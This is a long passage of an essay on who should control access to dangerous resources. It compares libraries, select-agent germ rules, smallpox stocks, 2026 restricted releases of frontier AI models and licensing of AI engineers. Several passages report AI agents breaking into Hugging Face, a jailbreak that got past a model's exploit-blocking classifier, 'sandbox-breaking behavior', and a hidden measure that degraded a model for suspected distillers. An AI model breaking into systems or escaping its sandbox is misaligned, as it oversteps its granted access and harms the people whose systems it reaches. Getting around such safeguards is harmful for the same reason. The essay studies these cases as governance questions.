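A profession's stated values are weak protection against a local government that rejects them. The American Library Association adopted the Library Bill of Rights in 1939, but the statement is not binding, since the association cannot bar a librarian from the profession or close a library. Many public libraries in the American South went on excluding Black readers for another two decades. In March 1961, police in Jackson, Mississippi, arrested nine Black students for sitting down to read in the whites-only library. The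 association added race to its statement that year.

Librarians have had more success protecting borrowers' privacy. In 1970, US Treasury agents asked several public libraries who had been borrowing books about explosives. The American Library Association protested, and in 1971 it advised libraries to release such records only under a court order or similar legal process. Nearly every state has since passed a law protecting library records. Many libraries also delete the record linking a borrower to a book once the book is returned, so that they cannot be made to hand it over later.

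### Who decides on today's restrictions

Early anthropologists recorded sacred songs and photographed ceremonies, often without proper consent, and libraries now hold these recordings and photographs. Some Indigenous communities allow only certain people to hear or see such material. In 2006 a group of mostly Native American archivists and scholars wrote protocols asking archives to consult tribes before giving access to culturally sensitive items. Some archivists objected that this conflicted with open access, and the Society of American Archivists did not endorse the protocols until 2018.

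Restrictions on access can be quite fine-grained. Warumungu people in central Australia helped design Mukurtu, archive software in which a user's family, gender and community standing determine what they can see. The Library of Congress has its own access policy for culturally sensitive Indigenous material. Klosek, who directs policy for the Association of Research Libraries, commends the Library's transparent procedures in *In The Vacuum Of AI Legislation, Libraries Have The Playbook* (2026).

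These protocols partly address Dahl's objection that experts have no special moral competence. The archivist knows how to store a recording, but the community decides who should hear it, so the people who would bear the harm make the moral judgement. A custodian of AI models would struggle to copy this arrangement, because a model that can break into computers threatens nearly everyone, and no single community can speak for them all.

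The Librarian of Congress can allow people to bypass some digital locks, the software in many products that stops people from copying a film, for example, or changing the program that runs a tractor. A 1998 law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, generally forbids bypassing a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, even for a purpose that would otherwise be legal. The Librarian can grant exemptions every three years, and has this power because the Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress.

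Anyone may petition for an exemption, and others may object. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, consults the NTIA, a federal telecommunications agency, and makes a written recommendation to the Librarian, who decides. Each exemption lasts three years. In the latest round, the Register recommended more than two dozen exemptions and the Librarian accepted them all, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). One of them lets the owner of a restaurant's ice-cream machine get past its lock to repair it.

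In the same round, the Copyright Office refused an exemption for people who test generative AI systems, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. The Register found that the law on digital locks was not the main obstacle to their research. The refusal came with what NTIA called an important clarification, that key kinds of research into AI's trustworthiness probably do not violate that law. This helps researchers who fear prosecution, but it does not restore access for those whose accounts developers have closed.

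The procedure has merits. Petitioners can read the arguments against them, the decision comes with reasons, and an exemption that no longer makes sense expires. But it is slow. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) opened the current round in June 2026 for rules that will apply from late 2027, and developers will have replaced today's frontier models several times by then. The Librarian can also permit people to break a lock but cannot permit anyone to sell them the tool for it.

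The Librarian can also make mistakes. In 2012 the Librarian declined to renew an exemption that let people unlock newly bought mobile phones for use on another network. More than 100,000 people signed a petition to the White House, and Congress restored the exemption in 2014. A custodian for AI would need a similar but faster route of appeal. It would also need stronger protection from dismissal than the Librarian has, since President Trump was able to fire one in 2025.

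### What librarians offer AI governance

Writers who connect libraries with AI make several claims that are easily confused. Some think librarians should help govern AI. Others want libraries to control what AI developers do with library collections. Few librarians have gone further and proposed that a body controlling the AI models themselves should be based on a library.

The case for librarians rests on their skills. In *How Library Science Principles Power Community AI Literacy*, Ruiz-Vazquez (2026), who helps to run a branch library in Austin, argues that questions about provenance, access and trust are library questions in a new form. "We do governance all the time," he says in the Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *Why Librarians Belong in the AI Governance Conversation*. He proposes a registry of AI tools that librarians have checked, starting with the five that local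 people ask about most. Readers could look up whether a tool trains on what they type, what it costs, where it tends to fail and what they shouldn't use it for.

A good catalogue would also help an overseer trace which models derive from one with a dangerous flaw, since people modify open-weight models and republish them under new names. But cataloguers largely depend on what makers disclose. Ruiz-Vazquez concedes that most vendors won't say plainly where their training data came from, and that his profession has no shared standard for evaluating AI tools. Someone also has to test a model to find out whether it can break into a hospital's network, because even a careful description won't show that.

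Cataloguing also gives power to whoever draws up the categories. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) retell the story of grain grading in nineteenth-century Chicago. Standard grades helped trade by letting people buy wheat without inspecting it. They also let the owners of grain elevators blend good wheat with poor until the mixture just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how. If an overseer sorts models into risk classes, developers will likewise do just enough to qualify for a lower-risk class.

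Klosek's best example is HathiTrust, which research libraries set up to hold millions of books that Google had scanned. Authors sued, and the courts held that copying books to build a searchable database was fair use, an exception to copyright. Readers can search a book still in copyright to learn which pages contain a word, but they can't read those pages. Researchers can also analyse the texts inside a secure computing system, and staff review the results before they leave the system. HathiTrust offers some of the benefit of a collection without giving anybody a copy, which is close to what an AI custodian would want to do.

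Another proposal would use libraries to widen access to the data used to build AI. Verhulst (2025), in *Why We Need a Carnegie Moment for the Age of AI*, notes that the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie paid for 2,509 libraries, and calls for new ones that would curate datasets for researchers and smaller developers. This could weaken the largest companies' hold on AI development. It would also increase the number of people able to build a capable model, which would worsen the unilateralist's curse.

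### When libraries guard their collections from AI

AI developers now ask university archives for letters, photographs and oral histories that exist nowhere else. *The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (Lo, 2026) gives archives a standard reply to these requests. An AI system may search a collection and cite what it finds, because the archive keeps the material and can switch the system off. By default, nobody may use the collection to train a general-purpose model. Lo, the university's dean of libraries, borrows the reasoning from conservators, who avoid irreversible treatments. Once a model has been trained on a letter, it is usually impossible to remove the letter from the model's weights.

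The protocol also includes a "Right to Stop", which lets an archive order a partner to stop using its material and even to destroy the model. Lo accepts that the makers of large commercial models are unlikely to agree. Eleven other universities joined him in a statement of shared practice, according to The Tulane Hullabaloo's *Tulane Libraries joins coalition setting standards for AI access to archival material*. The signatories share an anonymised record of the requests they receive and the terms offered. This is a sensible defence against a developer who would otherwise go from archive to archive until one agreed.

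Authors Alliance objects that this turns libraries into gatekeepers. The protocol requires developers to trace a model's output back to particular items, but nobody can do that reliably for material used in training, so the condition amounts to a ban. The ban covers whole collections because of the technology a reader uses, whether or not the items are sensitive. Enforcing it would be even worse, because a library would have to identify every user to keep companies out. Large firms have lawyers who can negotiate access, while students and small projects give up. The rules restrain only honest researchers, since dishonest ones ignore them. A library that hopes to sell access also has a reason to restrict material it used to give away.

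The essay favors leaving misuse to the law. If someone fakes a recording from an oral history, the victim can sue for fraud or defamation, just as a university deals with a plagiarist without banning him from the library. The essay does not object to rationing access. When automated programs strained the University of North Carolina's servers by downloading its digital collections, its librarians limited the traffic without asking why anyone wanted the material.

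The two sides disagree less than it seems. Authors Alliance accepts restrictions on particular items that could hurt identifiable people, and agrees that AI may have increased that risk by making it easier to identify anonymous people. For ordinary collections, it has the better argument. Its point about enforcement also applies to AI models, since a custodian would have to identify users and would burden small ones most. Its preferred remedy, suing afterwards, suits AI models less well. It works if the victim can find the culprit and money can repair the damage, and both conditions may fail after an attack on a hospital's computers.

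### Is a model a kind of library?

Some scholars think AI models resemble libraries in more than their problems of access. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that a large model should be seen as a new way of using information that other people have accumulated, and not primarily as an intelligent agent. A model summarises an enormous body of text, much as a library catalogue summarises a collection, but it can also rearrange that text on request. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a job-application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who co-wrote the paper, is blunter in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs* (2025), where he compares fear of uncontrollable AI to having nightmares about card catalogues running wild.

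This view is compatible with rules for AI. Farrell and colleagues point out that print acquired editors, peer review and libel law, and that markets acquired deposit insurance and a securities regulator, all after long effort and with mixed results. The view favours many such institutions over one custodian, and it shifts attention from runaway machines to who profits from other people's writing.

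In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) first defend the comparison to libraries. A photocopy of a biography refers to Shakespeare only because the biographer did, and they argue that even a sentence no one has written before can borrow its meaning from human text in a similar way. They then raise the difficulty that models seem able to invent a name for something new and keep using it correctly, though no human author used that name for that thing. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the simplest explanation is that the model has something like beliefs and intentions. This counts as evidence only for people who think that having beliefs amounts to behaving in ways that beliefs explain well, and many philosophers think it requires more than that.

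Farrell and Shalizi, writing two months before the break-in at Hugging Face by AI models became public, called it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They may be right about the motives, but an overseer can leave that question open. A model that is connected to the internet and can run commands can do damage whether or not it has motives. The library comparison doesn't help an overseer with this risk, because a card catalogue can't break into anything.

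Librarians can lend dangerous-looking books freely partly because so few readers could act on them. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources. They had a credible design within about three years, but they had doctorates, and they would still have needed plutonium to build it. Most people who borrowed the same books would have failed. An AI model can supply some of the missing skill, and for an attack carried out entirely in software it may supply nearly all of it.

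A model's weights can't be lent like a book, because a borrower could return the file and keep a copy. Using a model on its developer's servers is more like visiting a reading room. The customer sends in questions and takes away answers, while the weights stay where they are. A rival can still collect enough answers to train an imitation, much as a patient reader can copy out a manuscript.

Reading-room staff watch for razor blades and ink, and make a point of not asking what a reader will do with the information. A custodian of powerful AI would have to ask, because a series of innocent-looking requests may add up to an attack, and only someone who keeps the records can see the pattern. That is roughly what the Treasury agents wanted from the libraries in 1970. A custodian could still adopt the librarians' safeguards by keeping the records no longer than it needs them and requiring a court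 order before anyone else sees them.

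## Restricted access: from smallpox stores to withheld AI models

Librarians avoid asking why a reader wants a book, and until the 1990s American suppliers of dangerous germs asked their customers few questions either. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with ties to a white-supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by post on the letterhead of a laboratory he had invented. The supplier sent him three vials. Prosecutors could charge him only with fraud, because owning the bacteria was legal. Congress began regulating transfers of such germs in 1996, and after somebody posted anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001, it extended the rules to everyone who holds dangerous germs. AI developers adopted a similar method in 2026, with far less time to work out the details.

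### Who may handle anthrax

The American rules apply to select agents, which are germs and toxins the government has listed because they could severely harm people, animals or crops. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and APHIS, an inspection service in the Department of Agriculture, enforce the rules together through the Federal Select Agent Program.

A university that wants to study anthrax must register its laboratory and appoint a "responsible official", who answers to the government for it. A doctoral student who will handle the bacteria gives her fingerprints to the FBI, which checks for anything that disqualifies her by law, such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or, for most visitors, citizenship of a country that the United States considers a sponsor of terrorism. Because anthrax is in Tier 1, the most dangerous group, the university must also judge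 her reliability before she starts and watch for changes afterwards. Once she is approved, a log records when she enters the locked room, and an inventory records what she takes from the freezer. The laboratory needs permission to send samples elsewhere. The government can suspend her approval or the university's registration, and either can appeal in writing.

Inspectors made 196 visits in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *2024 FSAP Annual Report Infographic*. The programme's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* explains that their findings range from low-risk problems to those that can stop work at once. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) reported denying 18 people access that year.

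A background check can find only what is on record. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had worked with the bacteria for years and helped to improve the vaccine. He killed himself in 2008, before any court had tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, the attacker was someone a screening programme would have approved.

Strict rules can also drive away honest researchers. A 2010 executive order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, warned that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate work. It directed officials to identify the biological agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, which became Tier 1, so that the heaviest precautions would apply to only a few laboratories. That approach suits AI well, since most people want a frontier model for tasks like writing letters and making spreadsheets.

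### Two freezers and a forgotten box

Smallpox is controlled more strictly than anthrax. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and countries stopped vaccinating against it, so few people under fifty are immune. The last person to die of it was Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, who caught it in 1978 when the virus escaped from a laboratory in her building. Most laboratories then destroyed their stocks or gave them up. According to WHO, only two places may now keep the virus: the CDC in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk.

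Scientists at either site need approval from a subcommittee of WHO's advisory committee to use live virus. The full committee, which WHO convened in 1999, also oversees inspections of the two sites and the distribution of the virus's DNA to other researchers. The research must benefit public health, and WHO's member states must be able to get any resulting vaccines or treatments, according to *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024).

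WHO supervises the smallpox virus stocks held by Russia and the United States, but if either country turned WHO's inspectors away, WHO could only complain. It could not remove any of the virus. Its member states did not mean the arrangement to last. They recommended destroying the virus by June 1999, then allowed it to be kept temporarily for research. In 2024 they again endorsed keeping it, with another review due by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

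On 1 July 2014, a scientist found a cardboard box of old vials while clearing out a storage room near Washington. The room belonged to a Food and Drug Administration laboratory on the National Institutes of Health campus. Six of the vials contained smallpox, apparently from the 1950s, and the CDC grew live virus from two of them. WHO's inspectors had spent decades checking the two sites on their list, but nobody had a record of this box. In January 2024 the US government proposed requiring people to report select agents that they discover (Justia, 2024).

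An official custodian can misuse the material it holds, which is worse than losing track of it. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had made smallpox by the ton as a weapon while it was one of the two authorised holders of the virus.

Guarding the freezers also matters less as scientists get better at building viruses. The genetic sequence of smallpox has been public since the 1990s, and in 2018 Canadian researchers reported building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail. In 2021, WHO's committee noted that a laboratory had rebuilt the Covid virus from its published sequence before the laboratory's country had any cases. Keeping smallpox out of the wrong hands now requires watching the firms that sell DNA as well as the two freezers.

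### Anthropic chooses its first users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access only to about 50 organisations, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. The independent developer Simon Willison supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

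Anthropic needed no legal authority to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview, because it owned the model. It gave priority to companies that the internet depends on and to people who maintain widely used open-source software, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations across more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The test is sensible, but Anthropic applied it alone, and the announcement mentions no appeal for anyone it turned down.

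On 9 June Anthropic began using tiered access, which limits what users can do with the model as well as who can use it. It released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to Glasswing partners, and Fable 5 went on general sale. Fable 5 will plan a holiday, but if you ask it to write an exploit, a smaller AI system called a classifier blocks the request and an older model, Opus 4.8, replies instead. Anthropic set the classifier to block many harmless requests too, so a jailbreak, or a way past the classifier, will often unlock only something harmless.

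### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

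Amazon raised the concern after its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. If that is right, the order kept very little from attackers. But the claim rests on Anthropic's own tests, and the company had a lot of money at stake.

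Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it now needs an export licence. It had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in listed countries such as Russia and China, yet it applied to all foreigners. The order made no distinction between civilians and spies, and its nationality limits were broader than those in the select agent rules, which exclude people from a few named countries.

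It was also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it, since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce could argue that a rival might train an imitation on the model's answers, but Harvard Law Review notes that under the same regulations, merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority plausible, but notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already applied.

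Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. Export rules generally let a company ask the bureau that issued an order to reconsider, but the 2018 law behind them blocks most of the usual routes to court. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners" on 26 June, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. More than 100 American organisations qualified. "No one knows how these companies are picked," said John Coleman of a free-speech group, in The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. According to DW, Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, cooperate on future models and report malicious activity, and Lutnick kept the right to reimpose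 the restrictions.

Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, later told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). One department could therefore withdraw a product worldwide on evidence that neither the public nor the rest of the government had examined.

### OpenAI's two restricted releases

On the day of Lutnick's letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners. The US government had approved each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). Two White House offices had raised concerns, and the government had asked for a staggered launch under a voluntary review scheme that President Trump had created that month. TechSpot (2026) found the criteria for approval unclear. OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should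 not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including defenders. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

The federal testing centre, CAISI, examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stood by in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The public got access to the model on 9 July. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the government's request, but it had just seen its main rival lose two models overnight. Such a request is harder to contest than an order because there is no formal decision to challenge.

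In September OpenAI voluntarily restricted part of GPT-6 Astra after judging that the model had reached the "Critical" level in its internal safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI offered the model widely but kept its advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers, with other defenders to follow (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The testers protect critical infrastructure and include the US government, but OpenAI would not name the organisations, Fortune (2026) reported. Fortune also described security work as a critical source of revenue for OpenAI, so the company had a commercial reason to sell these abilities more widely.

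OpenAI had earlier favoured a more open approach. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that from February security workers could get more permissive models by proving their identity. In April OpenAI extended the scheme to thousands of individuals. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) called it neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves", but OpenAI did decide this centrally with Astra, at least for a time.

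| Restricted thing | Who decided on access | By what authority | On what criteria | Who heard appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox virus | WHO committee, with the two governments that hold it | Resolutions of WHO's member states | Benefit to public health | Member states can reopen the matter |
| Select agents | CDC and APHIS, after FBI checks | Acts of Congress | Published rules | The government department responsible |
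| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic | Ownership | Harm from an attack on the user's software | Nobody named |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Commerce Department | Export law, in a disputed reading | Nationality, then unpublished | The bureau that issued the order |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | US government and OpenAI | Voluntary request | Unpublished | Nobody named |
| Astra's hacking abilities, September | OpenAI | Ownership | Role in protecting infrastructure | Nobody named |

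Anthropic's arrangements have since come to look more like the select agent programme. Security teams and biologists can apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation, and in October the company set up three levels of access for security work, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. It keeps users' data for 30 days by default to check for misuse, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The classifiers have also become less prone to overblocking. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

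AI developers have an advantage over laboratories that supply germs because they can cut off a customer in seconds and see everything the customer asked. A laboratory can't instantly get back a vial of anthrax it has posted. A developer that agrees to keep no records can't review a customer's past requests, which is why OpenAI limits its most permissive models for customers who want that kind of privacy.

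### What a head start is worth

A developer also loses its advantage if the weights leak. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers, approving applications case by case. About a week later somebody posted the files online for anyone to download. Meta had checked who the applicants were, but it couldn't control what they did with the files once they had them.

Rivals can imitate a model without its file by training their own model on its answers, which is known as distillation. Fable 5 came with a classifier to detect large-scale attempts. It also had a hidden measure that made it less useful to anyone who seemed to be building a competing frontier model, as iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reported. Anthropic did not tell users when the hidden measure was active, so they could not object to it, just as the British Museum's readers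 could not object to the Private Case.

Even without copying, other developers catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, an open model could have matched Mythos Preview by August. Anthropic expected a longer lead, writing in early June that many other companies would have models of that class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. The estimates need not conflict, because an average lag across many abilities is weak evidence of when open models will catch up at hacking.

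Defenders can do a lot in four months. The first 50 or so Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, or about 200 each. Anthropic says the slow part is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws. If a partner's engineers can deal with three a day, 200 would take them 67 working days, or about three months, which leaves one month for customers to install the updates. A bank may manage that, but a small hospital with one overworked technician probably won't. For organisations like that, a custodian would do more good by paying for repairs than by withholding the model for another month.

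Each new model also finds flaws that earlier ones missed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has been checking its code with successive Claude models. Brian Grinstead, a senior engineer there, told Anthropic that each round had left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled what Mythos 5.1 had found. So defenders need a head start with every new model. The earlier fixes still help, because by the time an attacker gets an older model, Mozilla will have fixed most of the flaws it can detect.

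Restricting access also depends increasingly on classifiers and less on withholding the strongest model from the public. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 known flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, while Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, found 81.3% with its safeguards off. An attacker who could get past Opus's safeguards would have most of Mythos's ability to find flaws, and Anthropic admits that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

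### Who goes without

About 200 firms had access to Mythos in early June, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and people would probably need the most advanced tools. Those without access still benefit when the software they use is repaired. When Microsoft fixes Windows, for example, a clinic in Nairobi gets the update. Organisations that run their own software benefit less, because no Glasswing partner will look for flaws in a payment system that only one national tax office uses.

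The June order also cut off people who had already passed Anthropic's checks. Defenders of critical infrastructure lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, as Red Hot Cyber (2026) noted, and when the government relented, it let American organisations back in first. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies with foreign staff to trace every internal tool that might pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model. Those tools could include email assistants and sales software.

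The smallpox rules suggest a way to make restricted access fairer. Only two laboratories may hold the virus, but every WHO member state has a claim on the vaccines and treatments that come from it. A custodian of AI could likewise require anyone with early access to a model to share the resulting fixes, and to use some of that access to help secure software that poorer countries and volunteers maintain. Anthropic has made a start with $35 million in credits for open-source security, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

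Sharing repairs would not give other governments any control over their own access. A government whose hospitals lost their best security tool by order of a department in Washington has good reason to pay for an open-weight model that nobody can switch off. The head start shrinks as more governments do this.

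## Licensing people: should AI development be a profession?

A doctoral student needs FBI clearance to work with anthrax in an American laboratory, but only an employer's approval to take a job training frontier models. Some scholars want to license the people who build AI, much as states license doctors and the engineers who approve bridges. The access restrictions of 2026 applied to models that developers had already built, whereas a licence would give the people building a model a reason to be careful earlier, and perhaps a right to refuse.

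### What a licence adds to a job

A licence can restrict who uses a job title or who does the work. Boards in almost every American state restrict who may use the word "engineering", according to Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists. Oregon's board once fined a man with an engineering degree $500, partly because he had called himself an engineer in letters about the timing of traffic lights. A federal judge later ruled that he had a right to call himself one. Restricting the work does more for the public, because it stops unqualified people from doing it, whatever they call themselves.

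A candidate has to show competence to get the licence. American engineers usually do this with an accredited degree, four years' experience, references from licensed engineers and two exams, according to John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* in Communications of the ACM.

A professional also owes a duty to someone other than her employer, which lawyers call a fiduciary duty. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), a paper on chatbots, explains it with the example of a doctor and a patient. A patient can't tell whether she needs the operation her surgeon recommends, so the law requires him to be loyal to her interests. The hospital pays his salary, but it isn't entitled to have him operate on people who would be better off without surgery.

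If a surgeon harms a patient through carelessness, the patient can sue for malpractice. The court judges the surgeon by what other surgeons say a competent surgeon would do, not by what the jury would have done. *AI's Hippocratic Oath* points out that this rule protects careful practitioners as well as patients (Sharma, 2025). A medical board can also take away a surgeon's licence, which can end his career. The American Library Association has high ideals but can't stop anyone from working as a librarian.

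### Two walkways in Kansas City

On 17 July 1981, two walkways above the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed during a dance and killed 114 people. In the original design, both hung from the same long steel rods. The company making the steelwork proposed shorter rods, so that the lower walkway would hang from the upper one. This doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections, just as a person clinging to a rope has to hold twice the weight if someone else hangs from their ankles. The engineering firm stamped the revised drawings without checking that the connections would hold.

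Federal investigators explained the collapse within a year, and prosecutors brought no charges. In February 1984 Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint against Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the drawings, and Daniel Duncan, who had run the project for him. After a long hearing, a state administrative judge found gross negligence in November 1985. The board revoked both men's licences in January 1986, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 1988.

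The American Society of Civil Engineers held its own inquiry and, according to Sharma, rejected the argument that each engineer is responsible only for his own part of the work. It decided that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all of it. AI developers also divide work among large teams, and Sharma would apply the same rule to whoever gives a model final approval.

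Medical boards similarly review complaints, investigate, hold formal hearings in serious cases and allow appeals. Penalties range from a fine or extra training to loss of the licence. But Sharma concedes that the boards are short of money and staff, and that the public often sees their discipline as "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated." Missouri took four and a half years to revoke two licences in a case with 114 deaths and a clear physical cause. An AI board would have to act faster, or at least be able to suspend people during an investigation.

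### The case for an AI licence

Sharma argues that harmful AI usually begins with bad engineering. During the Covid pandemic, developers rushed out hundreds of tools to diagnose patients or predict the disease's course, some within four weeks. She cites a review of 62 such models that found none fit for clinical use, though hospitals had already begun using such tools. Licensed engineers who made such basic errors would risk their livelihoods.

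Under Sharma's plan, anyone building commercial AI would need a federal licence. Candidates would study safety and ethics as well as mathematics. A board would set and update technical standards and hear complaints, and half its members would come from outside the profession. Because engineers are reluctant to punish colleagues, Congress could give enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. Sharma prefers licensing to relying on ordinary regulation because the government can't match industry salaries and rules go out of date. Lawsuits often fail too, because victims can't prove what went wrong inside a model.

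Her best argument is that professional rules limit what employers can order. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean malpractice. Similarly, if the profession prohibited publishing the weights of highly capable models, Meta couldn't force its engineers to publish them. The company could dismiss an engineer who refused, but any replacement would also need a licence and face the same prohibition. This works only if people need a licence to do the work, not just to use the professional title. Otherwise, the company can give the job to somebody without a licence.

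A witness mentioned the idea at a US Senate subcommittee hearing, according to Fordham University's *Fordham Professor Chinmayi Sharma Imagines a Hippocratic Oath for AI*. The security expert Bruce Schneier was unsure whether it was feasible yet (*Licensing AI Engineers*, 2024).

Frank Pasquale, another legal scholar, argues in his 2020 book *New Laws of Robotics* that AI should complement existing professionals and not replace them, so that doctors and teachers keep authority over the tools used in their work. With Gianclaudio Malgieri, he has also proposed making developers of risky systems justify them in advance, which amounts to licensing the product instead of its engineers. Relying on existing professions suits a tool that reads X-rays, because radiologists already know what a good reading looks like. It helps less with a general model that can break into computers, since no licensed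 profession is responsible for everyone's computer security.

### Who is the patient?

Medicine may be the wrong comparison. By 2019, companies, governments and others had published at least 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, many of them resembling those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that such principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacks:

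- a common aim, backed by a duty to the patient
- a long professional history, from which doctors have learned what good conduct requires
- tested ways of turning principles into daily practice
- legal and professional penalties for people who break the rules

The first, a shared aim, is the hardest to supply. Doctors and patients both want the patient to get well. But a company that buys software to reject weak job applicants wants something different from what the applicants want, and the engineer who writes the software may never meet the company or the applicants. Mittelstadt notes that people behave less ethically when they are further from those they might harm.

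Sharma's answer is that the client is the public, but this gives an engineer less guidance than it seems to. If she has to decide whether a model should help users write exploits, both hospitals' security staff and the criminals attacking them would benefit, and both belong to the public or claim to. A patient can at least say what she wants. But civil engineers have long worked under codes that put public safety ahead of the client's wishes, and they manage because their duty is fairly specific. They must not approve a structure they know to be unsafe, and they must tell someone if the client builds it anyway. An AI engineer's duty could be just as narrow.

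An oath alone wouldn't be enough to change how AI engineers behave. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* proposes a "Hinton Oath" for them to take, as doctors do at white-coat ceremonies. Mittelstadt cites an analysis of many earlier studies in which codes of ethics made no discernible difference to behaviour unless organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

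The next difficulty is deciding which acts need a licence. Sharma says training a model clearly should, but leaves the board to decide about compiling the data or testing the result. She would exempt academic researchers and open-source volunteers because they don't sell a service to the public, though she accepts that other rules might cover them. The exemption makes sense for a student's project but less so for frontier models, because a volunteer who publishes dangerous weights does the same damage as a company. A licence for research done inside a company would also have to cover testing, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before anybody had released them. It might be simpler to license a few decisions, such as starting a very large training run, connecting an agent to real networks or releasing the weights.

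Licensing would also make refusals more effective. If hundreds of people build a model and one declines to prepare some data, a colleague will do it. According to Communications of the ACM, American engineering law requires a licence only of the person who authorises a design, however many others worked on it. If that person refuses to sign, the project can't go ahead. California's 2025 law gives more junior safety staff some protection if they report a catastrophic danger, but it doesn't give them the power to stop a model.

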